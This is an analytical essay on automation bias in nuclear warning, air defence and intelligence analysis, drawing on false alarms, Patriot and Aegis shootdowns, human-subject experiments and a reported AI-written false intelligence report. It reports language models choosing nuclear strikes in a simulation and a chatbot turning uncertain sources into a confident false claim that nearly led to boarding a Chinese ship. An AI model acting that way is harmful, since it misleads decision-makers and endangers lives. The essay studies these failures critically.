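The number of harmless alarms provides very little support for this view. If five of them (those of October and November 1979, the two in June 1980, and Petrov's) had each had a 45% chance of ending in nuclear war, all five would still have ended harmlessly about one time in 20. By the usual 5% standard, the count alone therefore cannot rule out any lower chance. Nobody seriously thinks the danger was that great, but that judgement rests on what we know about the procedures and the other evidence available to the officers.

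Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the five alarms as independent, although both June alarms had the same cause. The count is also subject to selection, since if one alarm had led to a large nuclear war, there might be no historians left to count the others. It is incomplete as well, because NORAD kept no records of false reports from its own computers and communications equipment before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only estimate that these occurred two or three times a year. A false-alarm rate can in principle be measured in peacetime, but NORAD had not collected the data to calculate one.

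One of the most frightening stories is hard to date. In his memoirs, former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November. Because the date is uncertain and Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, the story is weak evidence of how close a president came to having to decide.

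The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the Archive summarises, argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously to the June 1980 alarms if political tension had been high or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Such a coincidence was plausible. Less than three months earlier, in March, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in an exercise, and the possible course of one looked threatening enough to prompt another threat assessment conference. If that launch had coincided with the circuit fault, the satellites would have confirmed that missiles were in the air.

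The false alarms show that experienced people can reject a machine's report of a nuclear attack, even under great pressure. But these people had unusually good reasons for doubt. American officers could compare several sources and dealt with ambiguous detections every few days. Petrov did not trust his system, which was new. Automation bias would be harder to resist if the system had an excellent record and its user had little time and found its reasoning difficult to check.

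### A simulated crisis with an AI adviser

Tao's thesis experiment with 113 people came closer to those conditions. After four practice crises between the United States and North Korea, participants faced a fifth in which the warning indicators were fairly calm but the AI recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among those whose AI had been reliable in the practice crises, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had reported an absurdly high risk in one calm practice crisis.

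The reliable AI also raised participants' own estimates of the danger, so they apparently came to believe an attack was more likely and did not just use the recommendation as permission to strike. Seeing the AI fail once removed both effects.

The percentages imply groups of 35, 34 and 44 people. With groups this small, the observed gap of about 23 percentage points between the reliable AI and no AI is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be between 5 and 40 points. About two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and none faced the consequences of a real decision. The experiment also used only one test crisis, and different indicators might have produced a different result. No group was advised by a human expert, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Tao also did not vary how often North Korea attacked, so the experiment cannot show whether rarity itself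 makes people overtrust a detector.

The benefit of seeing the AI fail also needs a second test, because the practice failure and the error in the final crisis were both false alarms. Participants who saw the practice failure may have learned to weigh the AI's advice against the indicators, or just to ignore its alarms. Either lesson would have produced the same result in this experiment, but only ignoring alarms would lead people to dismiss a correct warning, as Tyler effectively did. To tell the two apart, Tao would have needed a crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading.

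Tao gives reasons why the effect might be smaller or larger in reality. With real stakes, leaders might try harder than survey participants, and they may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress, and a real system might combine thousands of indicators that nobody could read in time. Its users might have seen it succeed for years, not just in four practice rounds. In separate runs with two language models that are now long outdated, the reliable AI's advice raised the launch rate from zero to 90% for GPT-3.5 and from zero to 40% for GPT-4.

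### AI in nuclear warning

There is little public information about how armed forces use AI in nuclear warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. They understood that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. In the United States this means older, rule-based software that combines data from several command centres. Participants thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, but did not know whether it was considering generative AI.

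Workshop participants knew of no agreed American guidance or measures for deciding which uses of AI were acceptable, or for comparing AI with other ways to give leaders more time. Much of the existing equipment was also too old to run modern AI. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all stated that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the participants found no shared understanding of what that means in practice, and the promise does not necessarily cover the software those humans rely on to judge whether an attack is under way.

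The 1980 false alarms are a reason to doubt workshop participants' view that early warning is among the less risky uses of AI, at least where rule-based software merges streams of data. A faulty circuit produced reports of thousands of missiles. It was in a device that put the results of the sensor analysis into messages, not in the computer that did the analysis, and formatting messages is about as routine a task as a warning system has.

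Horowitz sets out the arguments for and against the view that AI would make nuclear war more likely. One argument for it is that engineers would have to train an attack detector on simulated data, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. Governments that trusted the system might also employ fewer watch officers, or none. Even if the officers stayed, one in Petrov's position might trust the system over their own judgement. The speed of AI-assisted conventional war could add to the pressure by making leaders fear losing before they had time to think.

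Software might prevent some of the mistakes people make when they are tired, angry or badly trained. It could also identify a launch faster, giving a president more time to consider the response. Armed forces test their systems, and because they want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, they have good reason not to hand warning over to software they cannot validate.

Better sensing and data fusion could have helped in some past cases. In June 1980, software that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data could have flagged the contradiction at once, and NORAD later added checks on its outgoing messages. In October 1979, better tracking of objects in orbit might have identified the rocket body. But fusion can also hide disagreement between sources. Officers rejected the June data partly because command posts were showing different numbers. If software had combined everything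 into one estimate and sent it to every post, the officers would have lost that clue unless the system also showed them where its sources disagreed.

AI may not give leaders extra time, either. Some workshop participants worried that quick AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner.

Horowitz suggests that both sides may be right at different times. When a technology is new, people may expect too much of it and fall into automation bias. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its real performance. He adds that a little too much distrust might help protect against automation bias in missile warning.

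This model fits technologies whose users regularly see both successes and failures. It fits attack warning less well because peacetime experience does not show whether a system would miss a real attack. Operators' trust could therefore become stable and look well calibrated while they badly misjudge the system's sensitivity.

Horowitz mainly argues that a state's willingness to risk automation depends on its confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate with the nuclear weapons that survive an attack. Leaders who are confident of this can wait to see whether missiles land before deciding, so they gain little from a faster but less reliable warning system. Leaders who fear losing their weapons or their own lives in the first strike have more reason to automate. Horowitz and colleagues made an earlier version of this argument in 2019. In 2026 Horowitz names North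 Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted, and suggests that American officials have been unenthusiastic about automation partly because they are confident in their own forces.

According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union developed its semi-automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, largely because it feared that an American strike would destroy its leadership. If Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

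American policy fits the argument less well. Wright calculated in 2015 that if a Russian attack destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, about 1,050 warheads would remain on submarines. The United States still kept plans to launch its land-based missiles on warning, before the attacking ones arrived. A president could therefore have had only minutes to decide whether to believe a warning, even with a very secure second-strike force.

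AI could also weaken the confidence on which Horowitz's argument depends. If an adversary used it to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, a state that now feels secure might want faster warning. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will be easy, because launchers can move before a strike reaches them and small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But a government can worry about its submarines without proof that they are vulnerable.

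## How military training and organisations shape trust in a system

A warning crew cannot learn from days without an attack whether its detector would catch one, so much of its trust in the system comes from the instructors who write the drills, the staff officers who write the procedures, the commanders who praise and blame the crew, and the manufacturers who supply reliability figures. This influence is easier to study in air defence than in nuclear warning, because air-defence crews have shot down the wrong aircraft and investigators have then examined their training and orders.

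### How an organisation sets trust

Suppose a trainee works through 200 simulated engagements on an air-defence console. His instructors want to teach the firing sequence, so they write scenarios in which the system classifies every track correctly, and they grade him on speed. Checking the raw data takes 15 seconds and never changes the answer, so he gets better marks if he accepts each classification without checking. He may also conclude that the system hardly ever errs, but the exercises are no evidence of this, because the instructors decided beforehand that the system would be right. Two hundred correct classifications in real operations would be evidence, because a system with an error rate of 1.5% would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes.

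Procedures can make it harder for operators to reject a system's assessment. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of running the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an unsure operator who does nothing lets it fire.

The choice of mode also affects who gets the blame. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with American military cadets, cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This favours caution in semi-automatic mode but firing in automatic mode, where an officer would have to justify stopping the shot. If she lets the system fire and it hits a friendly aircraft, she can point to the procedure, but if she stops it and the missile turns out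 to be real, she has overruled the system on her own authority.

Crew turnover limits what operators learn about a system's errors from their own experience. Suppose a system produces a convincing false track once every 500 hours on average. An operator who leaves after 200 hours at the console has about a 33% chance of ever seeing one, compared with 86% for someone who stays for 1,000 hours. In a unit that rotates its people quickly, most operators will know about these errors only if somebody has told them.

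Much of what operators hear about a warning system comes from the people who built or bought it. A claim that the system is combat-proven or has passed extensive tests may be true but still mislead a crew if the tests covered different targets or less crowded airspace.

An operator who trusts a system because of military training or organisation may not be showing automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if standard procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior levels of the organisation. Obedience and bias can look identical from the outside, so it is hard to tell from a shootdown what the crew believed.

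### How Patriot gained its reputation

Patriot entered service in January 1984. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on it since the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the Army had built to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for the opening of a nuclear war, when commanders would accept great risks and have no time for human control. Patriot operates lower down, among many kinds of aircraft, where targets are much easier to misidentify. Early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the first guidance to crews was not to use it.

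During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to control each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted with Patriot after the war. In Hawley's account, self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

The wartime record did little to justify that trust. Scientists soon disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had stopped. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence that the system could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft, which is a different task. The Army's limited evidence on that task was unfavourable. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft during the war, and similar errors in later operational tests.

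In 1992 he described the dangers of relying on automatic mode in an unpublished paper, but he failed to persuade the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious. The Army instead used less experienced crews and trained them for less time. Kahn and colleagues, who compared Army and Navy practice in 2024, found that the Army's official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

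Before the 2003 war in Iraq, army testers had information about Patriot's errors that its crews lacked. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later called the problem behind the friendly-fire incidents "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The inquiry board had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder, and British and US witness statements.

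The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The track met every criterion for a missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

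The software had classified the track by its flight path and other characteristics, including the missing reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, wait, or ask someone with a better view of the airspace. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified the track as its path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew. Asking was slow because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

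The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence of a hostile aircraft than it seemed. Coalition aircraft used encrypted and unencrypted codes, and nobody had loaded the unencrypted ones into this battery's equipment. The encrypted query worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. A power failure may have stopped both kinds of reply, in which case the missing codes made no difference. Still, a crew that knew it could make only one of the two checks would have had reason to give the missing reply less weight.

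The board listed firing doctrine and training among eight contributory factors. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. The better-known phrase, that crews should "trust the system without question", is Hawley's description of the Army's attitude before the war. It does not fully describe this crew, who did ask a question by radio but misinterpreted the lack of a reply.

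American investigators put more weight on the British equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The two inquiries agree on the facts. A working transponder or narrower criteria would have prevented the shootdown, and a crew that had practised with false alarms might well have waited. Any one of these changes could have been enough, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

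Under the definition of automation bias used here, the case against the crew is weak. They had little time and little contrary evidence within reach, and they made the check available to them. The case against the organisation is much stronger, because the people who wrote the criteria and the drills had months or years to consider how often such an alarm would be false.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how often a Patriot battery's missile alarms might be false. Suppose a battery tracks 2,000 friendly flights during a campaign. If one aircraft in 100 has a dead transponder, and a tenth of those fly a path that fits the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the battery can expect two false alarms. Suppose it can also expect 0.2 Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, and that Patriot would identify them all. Only one alarm in 11 would then be true. If the crew had only the alarm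 to go on, firing would make sense only if failing to stop a real missile did more than ten times as much harm as destroying a friendly aircraft. Narrower criteria that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and still caught every real missile would make half of the alarms true.

Patriot's overall record would have hidden this weakness. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 2003 war. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. A crew that heard only about the ballistic missiles would have thought the system excellent, and it may have been excellent against those missiles. But its alarms for anti-radiation missiles were much less reliable.

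### The second shootdown

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone ordered the launchers to "ready".

In early April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it could. The missile's own seeker switched on near the predicted target and found a US Navy F-18, whose pilot died.

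This error differed from the first. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a precaution to restore human judgement, but it turned a routine instruction into a command to fire. On Hawley's account, the director never decided to fire, so he cannot have been following the machine's advice. Overtrust may have contributed to the decision to keep using automatic mode, but the immediate cause was confusion about what an order would do.

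An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight, and the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with that training, since the Army had taught people to fire early and the board proposed to punish an officer for not overriding the system within seconds.

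The Air Force, which controlled air defence in the campaign, then went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

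The Army later made more considered changes. It added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question a classification. But in 2017 Hawley still thought that training was too short and that operators moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

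### Training or software

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that no crew can stay vigilant under those conditions, and that a badly trained crew turns any automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever the rules require of its operators. He had warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, 11 years before it came, which gives his explanation more weight than one devised afterwards. But he predicted the kind of error, not how often it would happen, and nobody has compared Patriot units that trained in different ways.

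Ding (2024) offers a rival explanation. Using case studies that include the 2003 shootdowns and the USS Vincennes, he argues that the choices senior procurement officials and contractors made about software development were central to how software contributed to the risk of accidents. He does not deny that operators made mistakes, but he thinks better training addresses a problem that users and developers should have dealt with together years earlier.

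Some of the evidence on Patriot fits Ding's view. The missile criteria came from the software. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that its combat identification performed poorly, and that the military could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors. Hawley himself criticises how the Pentagon buys such systems. Officials fix the requirements at the start and leave most serious testing until the design is nearly finished, when there is seldom time or money to change it.

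The two explanations are compatible, since developers decide which errors a system makes and trainers influence whether crews notice them. But they imply different priorities for what to fix first. For the Tornado, narrower criteria would have been the more reliable fix, because they would have worked even if the crew trusted the system and had only one minute to decide. Better training would have helped with a wider range of errors, including those nobody had thought to correct in the software.

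### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's ship-based Aegis system, like Patriot, finds and tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, guides interceptors to them, and can fire without human input while an operator supervises. Kahn and colleagues (2024) compare the two to show that organisations can run similar systems in very different ways.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode assigns an identity to every track | Crews can activate separate rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
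| Automatic firing | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless an operator stops it | The same, under a special setting |
| Normal practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and can do so manually even in an autonomous mode |
| Attitude in training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may malfunction, and emphasis on the crew's own responsibility |

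Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. The contrast is real, but the two services' systems also differ in design. Crews on the Navy's Aegis can automate one step and keep another for themselves, whereas Hawley describes the automatic mode of the Army's Patriot as mostly all-or-none, with few points where an operator can influence it. If Army crews deferred more to their system, its design may have been partly responsible.

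Distrust of equipment does not necessarily make a crew slower to shoot. In a 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, the Navy warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told sailors to send as many air units as possible to look at a contact that gave no reply. But if time was short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A ship's crew following that rule might have fired on the Tornado too.

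### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first with the Aegis combat system. Its crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew reported the climbing airliner as a military aircraft descending towards them.

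Published summaries do not quite agree that the crew of the Vincennes overruled a machine that was right, though writers often present the case as the opposite of the Patriot cases for that reason. In 2024 Kahn and colleagues, relying on a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*, wrote that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off but that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. In the 2026 cadet paper, the crew "rejected" a correct identification. Only the second account describes algorithm aversion, because the crew had to take in the advice before they could reject it.

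The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a more limited claim. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code that airliners use, although military aircraft can send it too. This was good evidence of an airliner, but the crew still had to interpret it. One operator also reported a military code, which he had probably picked up from a different aircraft at the airport. Some of the crew may therefore have believed that their equipment supported their judgement.

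If so, the Vincennes is a better example of people misreading a system under stress than of people distrusting one. Kahn and colleagues mention later Navy research that pointed to the design of the displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already expects. Confirmation bias could also have contributed to the Tornado shootdown, since a crew that expected missiles would have readily believed the missile symbol.

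The Vincennes shootdown is also weak evidence about the effects of Navy training. The sceptical manual dates from three years later, so the ship's crew cannot have learned from it. Three mistaken shootdowns, two with Patriot and one with Aegis, cannot show which approach is safer unless we also know how often crews using each system faced similar decisions and got them right.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

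Experiments can separate some of the influences on trust in a system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to aircraft wings and tails to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with part of the picture hidden.

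In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose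 to 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest.

The curve has the predicted shape, but it does not quite show that automation bias peaks at modest knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a group that switched more could be more gullible or better at admitting mistakes. Among people who had done badly during practice, they found that use of the advice became more accurate as AI background increased, from about 50% to nearly 70%, which supports the claim that people who know more about AI use it better.

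The upper end of the curve is also uncertain. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% figure therefore depends on very few people and on the kind of curve the researchers chose to fit, so an army could not use it to decide how much to teach its officers about AI.

### West Point cadets and the public

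In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers saw reasons to expect the cadets to defer to a machine either more or less than this group. Officers under pressure to act quickly might defer to it, but cadets also study military technology and the responsible use of AI, and expect to depend on such systems in combat.

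The cadets switched about 60% as often as the public. The paper's text gives the rates as 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar in both.

Switching answers is sometimes right, so how often people followed wrong advice matters more than how often they switched. The researchers measured this only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's on both measures.

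The researchers also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that training may reduce automation bias without reducing algorithm aversion, but the count behind that conclusion is doubtful. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so the cadets should have completed about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it cannot have left out the many trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the 44% mostly measures how often people had no reason to switch.

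### Did training make the difference?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Several other differences between the groups could explain at least part of the result.

Skill may be one reason for the cadets' low rate of switching to wrong advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has no evidence to weigh against the AI's advice, so switching may be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The cadets could more often see the correct answer for themselves. However, wrong advice can only draw people away from a right answer, and the cadets probably had more right answers to lose, which makes their low rate more impressive.

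The researchers controlled for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, and the difference between the groups remained. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. A person who can identify 70% of aircraft will get two or fewer out of five right about one time in six. Adjusting for the practice score therefore removes only part of any effect of skill.

The model's results also count against the idea that cadets resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI. If that were the reason, people with a stronger AI background should also have resisted it better within each group, and the model shows no clear sign of this. The cadets' resistance may have had more to do with how West Point selects its students, general military training, or how hard they tried. Cadets took the survey as part of a course and earned a small bonus for finishing it. A low practice score among the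 public may mean only that many people paid little attention to an online survey.

Another difficulty is that the public took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI a common subject of conversation, while the cadets took it three years later. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft needs no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from those three years. Repeating the survey with young civilians today would show how much the three-year gap matters.

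An experiment on training would be more informative still. West Point could randomly assign cadets to take its AI instruction before or after the test. Both groups would have passed the same selection and seen the same news about AI, so a difference between them would be good evidence that the instruction works.

Even then, a cadet at a laptop is in a very different position from a Patriot operator. Cadets have not spent months watching a system succeed. In the experiment they gave their own answer before they heard the AI's, while a Patriot crew sees the machine's label first. Enemy aircraft were also common in the experiment. The researchers never tested what people do when the system stays silent, so participants could make errors of commission but not of omission. Trained military personnel do follow wrong advice at times, and the naval mine hunters described earlier accepted some of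 their aid's wrong markings even when rested.

Unlike the public, the cadets also responded to how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, since officers ought to trust a tested system more than an untested one.

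In this experiment, though, the researchers chose at random when the advice would be right or wrong, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time, just like the other one. Participants had no way to know this, so it was reasonable for them to believe the description. But officers who give weight to what they hear about testing will trust a system too much whenever that information is wrong or concerns a different task, as the Army did after the Gulf War.

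## AI intelligence reports and target lists whose errors look plausible

American officers dismissed the false missile warning of June 1980 within minutes, partly because the numbers on their screens followed no sensible pattern. An AI-written intelligence report seldom contains such an obvious sign of error. A language model builds text from words that are likely to follow one another, so its false statements tend to read just like its true ones.

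### How an error loses its warning signs

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a freighter is carrying parts for enriching uranium. The manifest lists vacuum pumps, which many ordinary factories also use, and there is a 70% chance these are the kind an enrichment plant needs. In an intercepted phone call, two people discuss a delivery, and there is a 60% chance they mean this ship. The buyer is an obscure trading company, and there is a 50% chance it is a front for a weapons programme. If the three are independent and the conclusion requires all of them to be true, its probability is 21%.

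Suppose a ship's manifest, a call and a company's records each provide uncertain evidence that the ship is carrying enrichment pumps to a front company. A careful analyst would write "possibly" three times, which would make the reader wary. Software that combines the sources may instead state the conclusion in one sentence with no qualifications. The reader would then have to check all three sources to find the doubts.

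Fusion can also make one source look like two. Suppose 1% of such ships carry enrichment parts, and a report from a good source multiplies the odds by ten. Two independent reports would raise the chance to about 50%. But if one is a news article based on a leak of the other, there is only one source, and the chance is about 9%.

A report's format can hide the remaining doubts. A standard intelligence report used to take a trained person hours to write, so its headings and measured summary were some evidence that a professional had weighed the material. A chatbot can produce the same headings in seconds from any material. Readers who have trusted the format throughout their careers will probably keep trusting it, although it is now much weaker evidence of careful review.

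Analysts wrote plausible but mistaken reports long before they had chatbots. The mistaken American claims in 2003 about Iraq's mobile biological-weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, known as Curveball. AI makes such mistakes faster, and the person who sends out the report may never have seen the doubts it leaves out.

### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported an error that seems to have passed through all these stages. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a false report made using AI circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

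Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials took a closer look at the intelligence and discovered the error and the chatbot's part in it.

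All of this comes from sources CNN did not name. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the most careful breakdown of what they said. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch responded to CNN's questions. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion about how China would have reacted.

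CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced the mistaken interpretation. It is also unclear why officials looked again. If a routine final review caught the error, the military's safeguards worked, though very late, but if an officer happened to ask an awkward question, only luck prevented the boarding.

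The analyst may well have shown automation bias, but the officers who prepared the boarding apparently didn't know that a chatbot was involved, since officials had to discover it. The officers trusted a colleague's report, which is usually sensible. A warning about overtrusting AI would not have helped them unless someone had marked which parts of the report a chatbot had written.

One of CNN's sources said that AI tools had produced similar false statements elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites some officials who said that the tools put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that, according to several sources, younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. It also says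 that the government has no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

These are impressions, and nobody has published an error rate. But according to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people in the department entered tens of millions of prompts into its GenAI.mil platform within five months. If even one prompt in a million led to a dangerous false report, there would already have been dozens. It isn't known whether the analyst used that platform.

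### Why several reviewers may amount to one check

Suppose five people review every report, and each catches half of all errors. If their chances of catching any given error are independent, only one error in 32 gets past all five. But if half of the errors leave a visible sign in the text, such as an impossible date, and every reviewer catches all of those and none of the others, the five together catch no more than one would alone. Reviewers come closer to this second case as the text becomes more polished.

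Reviewers made this kind of shared mistake without AI in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. CIA officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had put it at the wrong address. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location, and that no stage of the review had caught the mistake.

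A reviewer adds an independent check only by consulting a source that could contradict the report. One colleague who reads the original manifest or telephones the port of loading is more likely to catch an error than five who reread the summary. A second chatbot may add little if it was trained on similar text and works from the same file. A reviewer who sees that four others have approved the report also has a social reason to approve it.

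Some reviewers do not check the facts in a target file. A military lawyer, for example, decides whether the law permits an attack on the target as the file describes it. If the file wrongly describes a school as a naval base, she can apply the law correctly and still approve the strike.

### Experiments with a wrong assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania tested what people do when a chatbot gives them a plausible wrong answer. Participants worked on seven puzzles of a type that tempts people into a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

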